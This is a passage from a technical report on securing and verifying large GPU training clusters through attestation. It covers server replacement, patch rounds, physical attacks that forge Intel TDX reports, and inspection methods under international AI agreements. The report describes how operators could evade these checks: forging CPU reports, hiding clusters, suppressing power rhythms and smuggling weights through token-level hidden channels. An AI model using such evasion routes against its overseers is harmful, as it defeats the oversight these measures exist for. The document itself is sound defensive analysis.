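Lasting replacements are rarer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. If that rate applies to whole servers, the example cluster would lose 20 to 51 servers a month. The four spares left after admission would last two to six days unless repaired servers came back. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 training servers, a ratio that would give the example cluster 51 spares. A few bad servers may cause much of the trouble. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions by operators.

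The approved software changes as well. Meta had 47 planned interruptions during the same 54 days, for reasons including firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or dataset. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes in three months, about 17% of all incidents on their platform. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. A customer therefore probably can't expect one software hash to stay fixed for a whole month.

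### Replacing a server

Suppose server 417, which holds ranks 3,336 to 3,343, stops responding. The coordinator can replace it in six steps:

1. It removes server 417 from the roster and revokes its certificate. The other members close their connections to it.
2. It creates new group keys, the keys that many members share to protect data such as checkpoints, and sends them to the remaining 1,023 servers. Server 417 may still have the old keys in memory.
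3. It checks the 13 reports from a spare, as at first admission, and confirms that the manifest lists the spare.
4. It gives the spare the eight free ranks, a certificate, the new group keys and the key to the latest checkpoint.
5. It signs a new roster, and every member confirms that it has received the same one.
6. All members load the latest checkpoint, compare its hash with the one that the coordinator recorded when the job saved it, and resume training.

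The hash in step 6 protects against a rollback. The operator's storage could return last week's checkpoint, which is correctly encrypted and would decrypt without an error. The new keys in step 2 protect only later data, so if server 417 dropped out because someone broke into it, the customer should assume that the attacker has any weights the server held.

Attestation adds little to the delay in replacing a failed server. Schambach and colleagues needed about 1.18 seconds to attest a VM with one H200. A server with eight GPUs and four switches might take perhaps 15 seconds if the checks ran one after another. Salpekar and colleagues found that getting a replacement from Meta's private cloud could take up to five minutes. They shortened this wait by keeping standby servers ready, and the coordinator can attest such servers before anyone needs them.

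It matters more whether the VMs on the healthy servers keep running. Lablup recorded 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 series, only four of which ended in success. If the software relaunched every VM at each attempt, six attempts would produce about 80,000 reports. If it restarted only the training program, the healthy servers would keep their keys and need no new check. The customer may still want an occasional full relaunch, since Protected PCIe offers no other way to renew the keys between CPU and GPU.

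### A series of claims

Each change in the members or the approved software ends one claim and starts another. Every claim in the series needs a start, an end, a member list, the software hash, and the hashes of the checkpoints with which it begins and ends. A training job might produce this record:

| Claim | Training steps | Members and software | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 41,000 | Original 1,024 servers | Server 417 failed at step 41,200 |
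| 2 | 41,000 to 58,000 | A spare in place of server 417 | Operator installed a new GPU driver |
| 3 | 58,000 to 90,000 | Same servers, new software hash | Training finished |

The job lost steps 41,001 to 41,200 because the latest checkpoint was from step 41,000. The servers did that work, but it is not part of the finished model. Wan and colleagues also describe engineers who deliberately go back several steps after a code change to confirm that the results match. The record can therefore have branches, and timestamps alone do not show which branch led to the final model. A reader has to start from the final model's hash and work backwards, checking that each claim begins with the checkpoint on which the claim before it ended.

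Training steps are also a better boundary than clock times because the members can change while training is under way. In the method that Salpekar and colleagues propose, the cluster trains several copies of the model, and when a GPU fails, only the copy that includes it stops while the others continue. Recovery still stalls the job, but on about 98,000 GPUs the method cut the stall from ten minutes to three. The recovering GPUs fetch the checkpoint directly from other GPUs, so the hash check has to cover that route too.

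A crashed server cannot sign a final report, so nothing checks the time between its last renewal and the crash, and the claim has weaker support for that period. The customer can accept this gap, since the server could have continued only with keys from the attested session. The customer can also go back to a checkpoint from before the last successful renewal, which strengthens the record of the computation but cannot undo a data leak.

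### Fixed intervals, events and short-lived keys

NVIDIA's release notes recommend regular attestation but give no interval, and practice varies widely. *ESAU* (2026), a protocol for groups of small connected devices, uses intervals of 30 to 60 minutes, while Keylime, a framework for attesting machines through their TPMs, defaults to two seconds. Targon, the network that puts GPU evidence inside a CPU report, repeats its check about every 72 minutes with a fresh nonce. Patidar and colleagues also describe payments to server owners on the same 72-minute cycle, so the interval may reflect accounting more than security.

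For the example cluster, 13,312 reports every 72 minutes come to 3.1 a second if the verifier spreads them evenly.

| Interval | Reports per second | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 6,656 | 575 million |
| 30 minutes | 7.4 | 639,000 |
| 72 minutes | 3.1 | 266,000 |
| 24 hours | 0.15 | 13,312 |

With each server checked every 72 minutes, the verifier would start a new check every 4.2 seconds. If each check took 15 seconds, about four would be in progress at any time. Without caching, certificate lookups would add up to 34 requests a second. At 10 KB per report, the archive would grow by about 2.7 GB a day, far less than the checkpoints take up.

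Shortening the interval between checks would not prevent the theft of model weights, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model in under two minutes. Periodic checks limit how long a problem goes unnoticed. Preventing theft depends on the firewall and the session keys.

Checking after events requires far fewer reports. Three server changes a day would produce 39, compared with 266,000 for the fixed interval. But someone has to notice the event. Software in the VM will detect a GPU reset, because the session key stops working, but it may miss an update to the TDX module on the host. According to *Document TDX module update*, a patch to the Linux documentation, such an update should have virtually no visible effect on running VMs, apart from a version field in later quotes. The operator could also suppress an alert that travels over its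 own network.

Short-lived certificates solve the problem of suppressed messages. The coordinator could issue certificates that expire after, say, 144 minutes and renew them every 72 minutes after a successful check. An operator who blocks renewal only gets the server expelled. One missed renewal does no harm, but a longer failure of the coordinator or of NVIDIA's service would stop the whole job. When a certificate expires, members must also close any open connections that relied on it, since TLS does not do this on its own. They also need a clock that the operator cannot turn back.

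The example cluster should combine immediate checks after known events, a renewal about every hour at a random moment within the interval, and certificates that expire after two missed renewals. The 72-minute interval is practical, and there is no evidence that a much shorter one would improve security much.

### When every server is out of date at once

Unlike a hardware fault, which affects one server, a newly published flaw in Intel's TDX affects every server with the same type of processor. Intel handles such flaws in rounds it calls TCB recoveries. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists three, dated May 13, 2025, August 12, 2025, and February 10, 2026. On each date Intel released new reference data, and a verifier using this data would rate affected servers as outdated until the operator patched them.

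The customer can choose when this happens. Intel supplies the new data immediately to verifiers that request the "early" version and 12 months later to those on "standard", which is the default. A verifier with default settings will therefore not enforce the February 2026 round until February 10, 2027, although the flaws have been public since February 2026. Between those dates, a verifier can request a particular round by number, as Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* on the company's forum. The claim should state the round, because "up to date" can refer to different rounds depending on the verifier's settings.

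Intel delays enforcement because enforcing a new round immediately could deny service to a large share of users whose machines have not yet received the patch, according to its documentation on SGX attestation. A year is a very long grace period for valuable weights. A better policy would use the early data and set its own grace period, for example 14 days for most flaws and zero for a flaw that lets the host read a VM's memory. Intel's guide to its Trust Authority service describes the necessary checks, which cover the platform's status, the date of its patches and the open advisories.

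The customer's verifier should get its reference data directly from Intel, not from a cache the operator controls. Intel describes how a platform owner can create a grace period by downloading the old data the day before a new round and serving it from a local cache while the servers are being patched. Every verifier that uses the cache will treat servers without the new patches as up to date until the old data expires.

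The data can also be wrong. In May 2025, Intel's service required a BIOS update for one flaw when a lighter microcode update was enough, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. Correctly patched machines could therefore look outdated. In two other rounds, Intel's library could omit advisories for the TDX module from its list, although the overall status was correct. A policy that accepted outdated servers unless a certain advisory appeared might have accepted servers it should have rejected.

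How much a fix disrupts training depends on which component needs updating. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, the February 2026 round of fixes required only a new TDX module, while the August 2025 round also required a new BIOS. A BIOS update requires restarting the server and its VM. Replacing the TDX module also used to require a reboot, according to the Linux patch series *Runtime TDX module update support*. *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1* (2026), a request to add code to Linux 7.2, includes support for replacing the module while VMs keep running. A quote generated after the replacement shows both the module version at VM launch and the current one, so the verifier can tell which VMs started under the flawed version.

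If all servers need a restart, the operator can update them in groups or all together. With 51 spares, updating 1,024 servers would take 21 groups. If each swap stopped the job for ten minutes, the recovery time that Salpekar and colleagues give for a much larger cluster, the swaps would take three and a half hours. A single stop is probably quicker if the operator can restart all the servers in parallel, and it avoids having the manifest accept both old and new versions. Wan and colleagues avoid further stops by holding back code changes until a failure interrupts the job anyway, and an operator could do the same with patches that are not urgent.

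But a single stop puts a heavy load on the verifier. A verifier that can handle only 3.1 reports a second would need 72 minutes to readmit the cluster, and the idle time would total about 9,800 GPU-hours. The customer should size the verifier for this peak and ask NVIDIA whether its online services can handle it.

Before installing an update, the operator should confirm that NVIDIA has published reference values for it, since each driver and firmware version has its own, as an IETF wiki page on the service shows. The customer then tests the update on a few spares, signs a manifest with the new values, and removes the old values once all servers run the new version. Testing on spares is especially important for GPU firmware, because NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that servers running Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

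Patching does not fix claims made in the weeks before the update, because they depended on vulnerable hardware and an attacker may have known about the flaw before Intel published it. The customer can use the archived evidence to re-evaluate the reports from that period under the new rules and mark the affected claims, but no later check can establish whether anyone exploited the flaw.

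## What an operator with physical access can forge

A firmware patch stops software attacks, but an operator with physical access can also open a server, attach equipment to it and put it back in the rack. Intel and AMD designed their confidential VMs to withstand hostile host software, and they assume that someone else keeps unauthorized people away from the hardware. In the example cluster, that job falls to the operator, whom the customer may want to check.

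### What the chip makers promise

The memory bus in this table is the set of wires between a processor and its memory chips.

| Attack | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software on the host | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Reading memory once, for example after a theft | In scope | In scope | Not listed separately |
| Tap on the CPU's memory bus | Out of scope | Out of scope | A stated goal, but left to the CPU |
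| Tap on PCIe | Relies on encryption by the driver and GPU | Relies on encryption by the driver and GPU | In scope |
| Tap on NVLink | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unencrypted on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell |
| Probing inside a chip or causing faults in it | Out of scope | Out of scope | Probably out of scope |

Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of what TDX protects. Against software attacks, TDX keeps memory secret and unaltered and prevents replay, in which an attacker restores old contents. Against physical attacks, Intel rates secrecy as "partial", and TDX does not prevent replay. Its basic mode does not protect memory from physical alteration either. A stricter mode, which stores a check value with each block of memory, gives partial protection. The check values take up space that error correction would otherwise use, so the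 memory becomes less reliable.

In an older white paper, Intel said that TDX helps defend against active attacks on the memory interface, including altered and relocated contents, and excluded only replay. Customers should go by the newer paper, which describes narrower protection.

Neither the CPU makers, Intel and AMD, nor NVIDIA covers a tap on the CPU's memory. Intel and AMD exclude bus taps. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against devices on the memory bus, which seems to fill that gap, but they also write that the CPU maker's technology protects the VM's data in host memory. They do not define the "sophisticated" physical attacks that NVIDIA excludes.

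The customer has to trust the place where the server is located. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that an attestation report gives no details about that place.

### Physical attacks published since 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on encrypted server memory, all requiring access to the inside of the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an equipment cost of under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the WireTap attack takes under 45 minutes and the TEE.fail attack about 15. In the table, DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and SGX is Intel's technology for isolating single programs.

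| Attack | Products affected | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Xeon with DDR4, according to Intel | Secrets from protected memory | Low, according to the paper's title |
| WireTap | Third-generation Xeon with DDR4 | An Intel signing key, enough to forge SGX reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | An Intel signing key, enough to forge SGX and TDX reports; on AMD, signing keys from inside a VM | Under $1,000 |

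The Intel key in TEE.fail came from a machine rated fully up to date in Intel's data. According to the Ritual survey, a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements then passed verification at the highest trust level. A verifier that follows every step of the CPU check would still accept such a forgery, because its signature traces back to Intel.

AMD's reports come from the separate Secure Processor, whereas Intel's signing keys pass through main memory, as *TEE Anchor* notes. Chuang and colleagues did not report taking AMD's report-signing key, but they did take keys that software inside a VM was using. That is still serious for a cluster, because the coordinator's certificate is tied to a private key in the VM's memory. An operator with that key could impersonate a properly admitted server without forging any report.

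Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this weakness. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms which Xeon generations the attack affects and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption on existing processors, so the weakness will remain for as long as that hardware is in use.

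A vendor may still patch an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access, this one on the Secure Processor, and AMD released fixes in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone, without physical access, to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

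### How one stolen CPU key undermines a composite

An operator who has the Intel signing key of server 417 can write a CPU report with the approved launch measurement, the right register values and any report data. Server 417 then appears to the verifier to be running the approved VM, even if no such VM exists.

The proof that the GPUs belong to that VM fails too. It depends on measured software that holds a session key with each GPU, and the only evidence for that software is the CPU report. The operator can collect genuine reports with the correct nonce from eight GPUs anywhere and put their hash in the forged CPU report, so every GPU signature is valid and the hash matches. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this weakness on Phala's dstack, software for running applications in TDX VMs. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's attestation while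 their workload ran without protection.

TEE-IO would not help, because the VM's confirmation of which device it accepted also reaches a remote verifier through the CPU report. The check of the NVLink connections still works only if the GPUs and switches themselves sign the list of their neighbors.

Once the coordinator admits the false server, the operator holds a valid certificate, eight ranks and the group keys for the checkpoints. The operator can then decrypt every checkpoint saved with those keys, even though only one server in 1,024 is false.

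The machine that hosts the coordinator is an even better target. An operator with that machine's CPU key could present a false coordinator to the customer, receive the manifest and issue certificates to any machine. The customer can avoid this fairly cheaply by running the coordinator on its own premises, since the coordinator is a single program that needs no GPUs.

### What survives each compromise

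| Compromise | What still holds | What fails | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CPU key, verifier checks chip identities | GPU identities and firmware, and the other 1,023 servers' reports | Software evidence and GPU binding on that server | 1, plus secrets shared by the whole job |
| One CPU key, verifier ignores chip identities | GPU identities and firmware | All software evidence and GPU bindings | Up to 1,024 |
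| CPU key of the coordinator's host | Device reports, if a second verifier checks them | Member list and certificates | 1,024 |
| One GPU key | Software evidence from the CPU | Identity and firmware of that GPU, and its binding to the VM | 1, plus data that other servers send it |
| Tapped NVLink on Hopper | Every signature and binding | Secrecy and integrity of traffic between GPUs | 1 per tapped server |
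| Tapped NVLink on Blackwell | Signatures, bindings and the encrypted data | Secrecy of how much data moves and when | 1 per tapped server |

The first two rows differ because Intel's certificates tie each signing key to a chip identifier. A forger can change the measurements but not the identity of the chip that the key came from. One stolen CPU key, eight GPUs and four switches could fill all 1,024 places if the verifier ignores identities for all three kinds of device. The verifier would then count 13,312 valid reports from 13 sources.

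Checking identities works much better against a thief with one key than against an operator with 1,024 machines. Extracting a key from every server, at 15 minutes each, would take 256 hours, or about 11 days of continuous work, plus the time to open and reassemble the servers. That is a rough lower limit, but a large company could spend many times as long on it.

If an operator forges a CPU report, the GPU evidence is still valid. The customer can still conclude that the 8,192 listed GPUs exist, run approved firmware and answered a fresh nonce, but can no longer conclude that all of them worked on this job or that they did nothing else.

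If a GPU key is stolen, by contrast, the VM's software is still sound, but the VM may agree on a session key with an impostor and send it data meant for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues did not need a GPU key, because a genuine GPU signed for them. A firmware update could replace a leaked attestation key, but verifiers would also have to reject the old certificate. If the permanent identity key leaked, the customer would have to stop using the GPU.

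A tap on Hopper's NVLink leaves no trace in any report, so only the practical obstacles that NVIDIA cites stand in its way.

### Tying a VM to a known data center

If physical access is the problem, a verifier can ask for proof that the server stands in a building where nobody would tamper with it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add a second root of trust for this purpose. The CPU maker vouches for the processor as before, and the cloud provider vouches for a TPM, a security chip, in the same machine. In the stronger version of the design, for a customer who rents a whole server, the steps are:

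1. While the server boots, the physical TPM records the host's software, including the hypervisor and a virtual TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the host software is in the approved state. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its CPU report.
4. The verifier checks the CPU report, the TPM evidence and the provider's certificate for the physical TPM.

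If an operator tries to pass off TPM evidence from a machine in a real cloud as evidence for a VM that runs elsewhere, the keys or the boot measurements won't match. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype with TDX on Google Cloud. The design does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the runtime registers needed for the comparison.

Without such a design, it can be impossible to tell where a VM is running. According to the Ritual survey, anyone can run Google's published VM firmware on a server in a basement and obtain TDX evidence that looks the same as evidence from a Google data center. Azure already signs a statement that a VM is running in Azure, but its tenants depend more on Microsoft's own software.

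Rezabek and colleagues assume that the cloud provider will not tamper with its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This is reasonable for a customer who rents servers through a middleman and trusts the large cloud company behind it. The assumption does not help if the operator owns the building and certifies the TPMs, because the second root of trust then depends on the operator's own word.

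The design also does not consider physical tampering, so it assumes the CPU's signing key is safe. An attacker who stole that key could in principle forge a report that names the TPM key of a genuine cloud server. To rule this out, the verifier should also check the CPU's identifier against a list from the provider, an option Rezabek and colleagues mention.

### Registers of known chips

A register turns such a list into signed evidence. In *TEE Anchor*, the organization that manages the servers signs a certificate for each CPU's permanent identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The comparison added about 5 milliseconds per check in tests and requires no TPM. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly but cover only Intel processors.

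Registers of this kind protect against keys extracted from unlisted machines. Someone who buys a used server, extracts its key and forges perfect reports still cannot pass the server off as a listed one. A register does not protect against a dishonest operator who signs it, and *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines.

It therefore matters who signs. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations that shares its name with the design by Rezabek and colleagues, keeps a joint register of chips and their locations. New entries require a majority vote, and members can visit the hardware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only this human check was in operation, and checking CPUs one by one does not scale. A visit also shows only where a machine was that day.

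For Intel servers, a factory reset can limit the damage from keys stolen earlier, such as before delivery. The reset gives the platform a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply. An operator could then extract the new key, so the customer would want a witness at the reset and a seal on the server immediately afterwards.

The attacks have already changed how some networks admit servers. The Ritual survey found that every blockchain network that published a response either already required more than a valid attestation report for admission or added such a requirement. Targon, the GPU rental network, also needs checks beyond attestation because it has to withstand malicious server owners, whom Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

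### Seals, duplicate checks and revocation

Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could certify servers outside the large clouds by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. This addresses the threat from the operator, who doesn't control the authority. But the enclosures and sensors only show afterwards that someone opened the server, by which time the weights may already have been stolen.

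Ordinary repairs would also break seals often, since dozens of servers in the example cluster might fail each month. Either a witness attends each repair, or the operator swaps in a sealed spare and leaves the failed server closed until someone can inspect it. The second option seems more practical, but it requires more spares.

Checking for duplicate identities takes almost no effort and detects a key being used in two places at once. But each verifier can check only its own customers, so an operator could use the same server identity for a second customer with a different verifier without either verifier noticing. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public register of TPM attestation keys that would reveal such reuse. Even a complete register would not catch an operator who switches off the real server before using its stolen key, because the identity would then appear only once.

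Revocation works only after someone discovers the theft. A forged report looks the same as a genuine one, and opening the case does not change Intel's rating of the platform. *TEE Anchor* lets the owner withdraw a server's certificate without waiting for the chip maker. This helps an honest owner who finds a broken seal, but a dishonest one would have no reason to use it.

Firmware updates cannot restore trust in attestation reports from AMD's Milan processors. A forger with the secret that Shen and Qin extracted can sign a report for any firmware version, including unreleased ones. Shen and Qin report that AMD saw no need to act because the attack builds on a flaw the company had already disclosed. A customer who does not trust the operator should therefore exclude Milan servers from the manifest, whatever firmware version they report.

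## What an outside inspector must check besides the claim

Unlike a customer, an inspector under an international agreement can't take the job elsewhere if the evidence seems doubtful, and may face an operator who wants to cheat and chooses what to show. Suppose the agreement caps the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and the inspector receives a valid claim for a permitted run on the example cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements, and the four that name a cap put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for Hopper, the cluster would pass the lowest cap in three and a half days and the highest in almost ten years.

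*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the inspector's job into four parts: confirm that declared work happened as declared, confirm that it obeyed the rules, rule out undeclared work in known data centers, and rule out hidden data centers. A cheat will choose whichever part has the weakest checks. The cluster claim is good evidence for the first part. But it shows only that the listed machines answered during the job, so it can't rule out unlisted machines or work done at other times.

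The gap in time is easier to close, because the inspector can require an unbroken series of claims for every server, including idle ones. When checks cannot establish what a chip is doing, the regime Koopmanschap and Barten prefer requires the operator to switch it off and inspectors to confirm that it stays off.

### Matching the chips with sales and installation records

To look for missing machines, the inspector needs a list that the operator did not write. The chip maker knows which GPUs it sold and to whom, and the company that installed the servers knows what it put in them. The numbers should balance:

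GPUs delivered = GPUs in servers + GPUs in storage or repair + GPUs sold or destroyed

Suppose the sellers' records show 9,000 GPUs delivered. The operator has 8,240 in its 1,030 servers, 200 in storage, and paperwork for 160 that went back to NVIDIA. That leaves 400 unexplained, enough for 50 more servers. The inspector should compare the identities of individual GPUs as well as the totals, because an operator could fill a gap in the count with GPUs bought from someone else.

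Attestation is more useful with a complete sales register. Every GPU on the register must answer a fresh nonce, and any that doesn't must be found in storage or have a destruction record. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to the end of their lives. This is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

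Chips already sold are the main difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covered only about 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, about 120 times as many as the example cluster has. An inspector can therefore account for one operator's chips fairly well, but not yet for a whole country's.

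### Comparing power and cables with the declared hardware

The inspector can make a second count of the GPUs from the site's electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100 GPUs (a Hopper model) at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each, so the example cluster should draw roughly 8.2 megawatts. If the site draws 10 megawatts, the difference could run another 1,800 GPUs. The meters must also cover any generators on the site. A 5% error in the estimate would hide about 400 GPUs, so this method can reveal an undeclared hall but not ten altered servers.

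The inspector can also compare the work declared with the work the chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so chips may perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for a run declared at 10²⁵. An operator could falsely claim to repeat calculations and use that third of the cluster's capacity for something else. Attestation helps because the measured training image should show whether the program repeats them.

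Power use can help reveal training at sites that claim only to run finished models. Training repeats the same steps, which gives its power draw a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses 0.9 cycles a second as an example for training and 0.5 for fine-tuning, and its model of ordinary use has no such rhythm. However, a site's power equipment can hide the rhythm by suppressing the narrow band of frequencies it falls in, while the rest of the pattern looks normal. The test would not help at the example cluster, because its operator declares training.

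An inspector should also count the cables. Every occupied switch port should lead to a declared server, and every fiber that leaves the hall needs an explanation. Baker and colleagues recommend following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check a nuclear plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping.

These checks don't cover a building the inspector doesn't know about. Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A hidden copy of the example cluster would be just under 10 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, rooftop coolers look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 GPUs fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis,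 and intelligence agencies may do better. But if the operator actively conceals the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

More exotic hiding places, such as underwater data centers, may be less practical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train frontier models. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience with such construction, so each project would create potential informants. They put considerable weight on whistleblowers and staff interviews, which need no new technology. Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 contributors, although a violator could work with a smaller, carefully vetted group.

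### Opening a sample of the servers

Records and power meters cannot show that someone has modified a declared server, for example to extract its signing key. For that, somebody has to open it. Opening all 1,024 would stop the job for a long time, so the inspector takes a random sample. If 10 servers have been altered and the inspector opens 200, the chance of missing all ten is:

(824/1,024) × (823/1,023) × … × (815/1,015) ≈ 0.11

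| Altered servers | Chance of missing all, 50 opened | 200 opened | 400 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 8% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Whether 11% is acceptable depends on the threat. Sampling gives a customer little assurance, because one altered server may be enough to steal a model. The inspector, however, is looking for a large hidden run, and the 80 GPUs in ten servers would need about a year to reach 10²⁴ operations at the rate assumed earlier. Ten servers would matter under a stricter agreement, such as the proposal that monitors clusters as small as 16 H100s.

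Opening 200 servers at once would take a fifth of the cluster offline. Four unannounced rounds of 50, a month apart, would be much less disruptive and almost as effective. If ten servers were permanently altered, these rounds would miss all of them about 13% of the time. The operator must not learn the selection in time to swap machines. At each server, the inspector should also send a nonce from a portable computer and check that the identities in the reply match the claim.

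The calculation assumes that an inspector who opens an altered server always notices the alteration. If inspectors recognized only half of the alterations, they would miss all ten altered servers about 36% of the time when opening 200. Inspectors therefore need photographs of an untouched server and perhaps X-ray equipment, since a skilled operator could hide a device under a chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware. The scale's creators do not consider that level feasible yet.

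### Recording the traffic at the cluster's edge

Between visits, the inspector can watch what enters and leaves. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for every cable that joins the cluster to the outside world. It builds on the "digital perimeters" that Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The process has five steps:

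1. The device replaces parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers, with random values.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the inspector only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility.
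5. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the recorded output.

Neither the inspector nor the operator may choose the random values alone, because either could hide a message in them. Each therefore commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. They could use the same method to choose which servers to open.

Spot checks work well on these records. If the operator misreports a fraction p of them, k random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 challenges, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is.

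The example cluster encrypts its checkpoints, so the device would hash encrypted data and the operator would have to store the keys for later checks. Cankaya and colleagues warn that freely chosen keys could carry hidden messages, and suggest generating them jointly as well.

The device is designed for sites that answer users' requests, where the answers are the largest remaining leak. Repeated runs of a model can differ slightly, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token without failing the check. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, 8,192 GPUs would need about eight weeks. A cluster that only trains models has less room to hide data because it doesn't produce a stream of answers.

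The device also has no effect on a hidden computation whose results stay inside, and a technician could carry those results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring to others. They have not tested the hardware yet. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second.

### Who runs the verifier and who holds the root keys

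The evidence in the claim depends on root keys held by Intel or AMD and by NVIDIA, all US companies. These companies also decide which firmware is approved and which certificates are revoked. How much this matters depends on who inspects whom. US inspectors checking NVIDIA GPUs in China can rely on a US company, although the Chinese operator may fear a back door or a false accusation. Chinese inspectors in the United States would face an operator and chip makers that answer to the same government. Under a secret order, a chip maker could certify a computer program as a genuine GPU, and every signature check would pass. US inspectors would have the same doubts about chips from Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing.

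A rival state can run its own verifier on the archived evidence. This protects it against a dishonest verification service, but the certificate chains still end at a US company's root key. To depend less on that key, both sides could watch each GPU sign a nonce at installation and record its public key. The inspector would then have an independent list of approved devices, but no proof that the chips keep their private keys safe.

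Baker and colleagues think it may also be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the chip maker to the verifier by revoking the old keys. The verifier would still have to trust the chip itself. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) evaluates ways to detect tampering during design and production, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

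A rival is more likely to accept a system that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device in which each side supplies its own processors and uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, to watch what the other side's processors send. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post on this approach, argues that chips trusted by both sides are probably unattainable, but that adversaries can agree to physical inspections.

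Operators may find it easier to trust inspectors from a neutral agency than from a rival government, according to Baker and colleagues, but an agency takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power. In nuclear arms control, the IAEA has inspected as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. A compromise would be a national office that hires citizens of other countries for sensitive work.

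### What the claim reveals about the operator

A competitor can learn a lot from even a short claim. If it shows that 8,192 GPUs worked for 40 days, the competitor can estimate about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and make a fair guess at the size of the model. A series of claims also shows how often servers fail and when the training software changes. Matching software hashes show that two jobs use the same program.

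The inspector does not need all of this information. Baker and colleagues consider who owns chips much less sensitive than how the chips are used, and note that the United States and Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The operator could therefore give the inspector the full list of devices but only a summary of the training run, such as "fewer than 10²⁶ operations".

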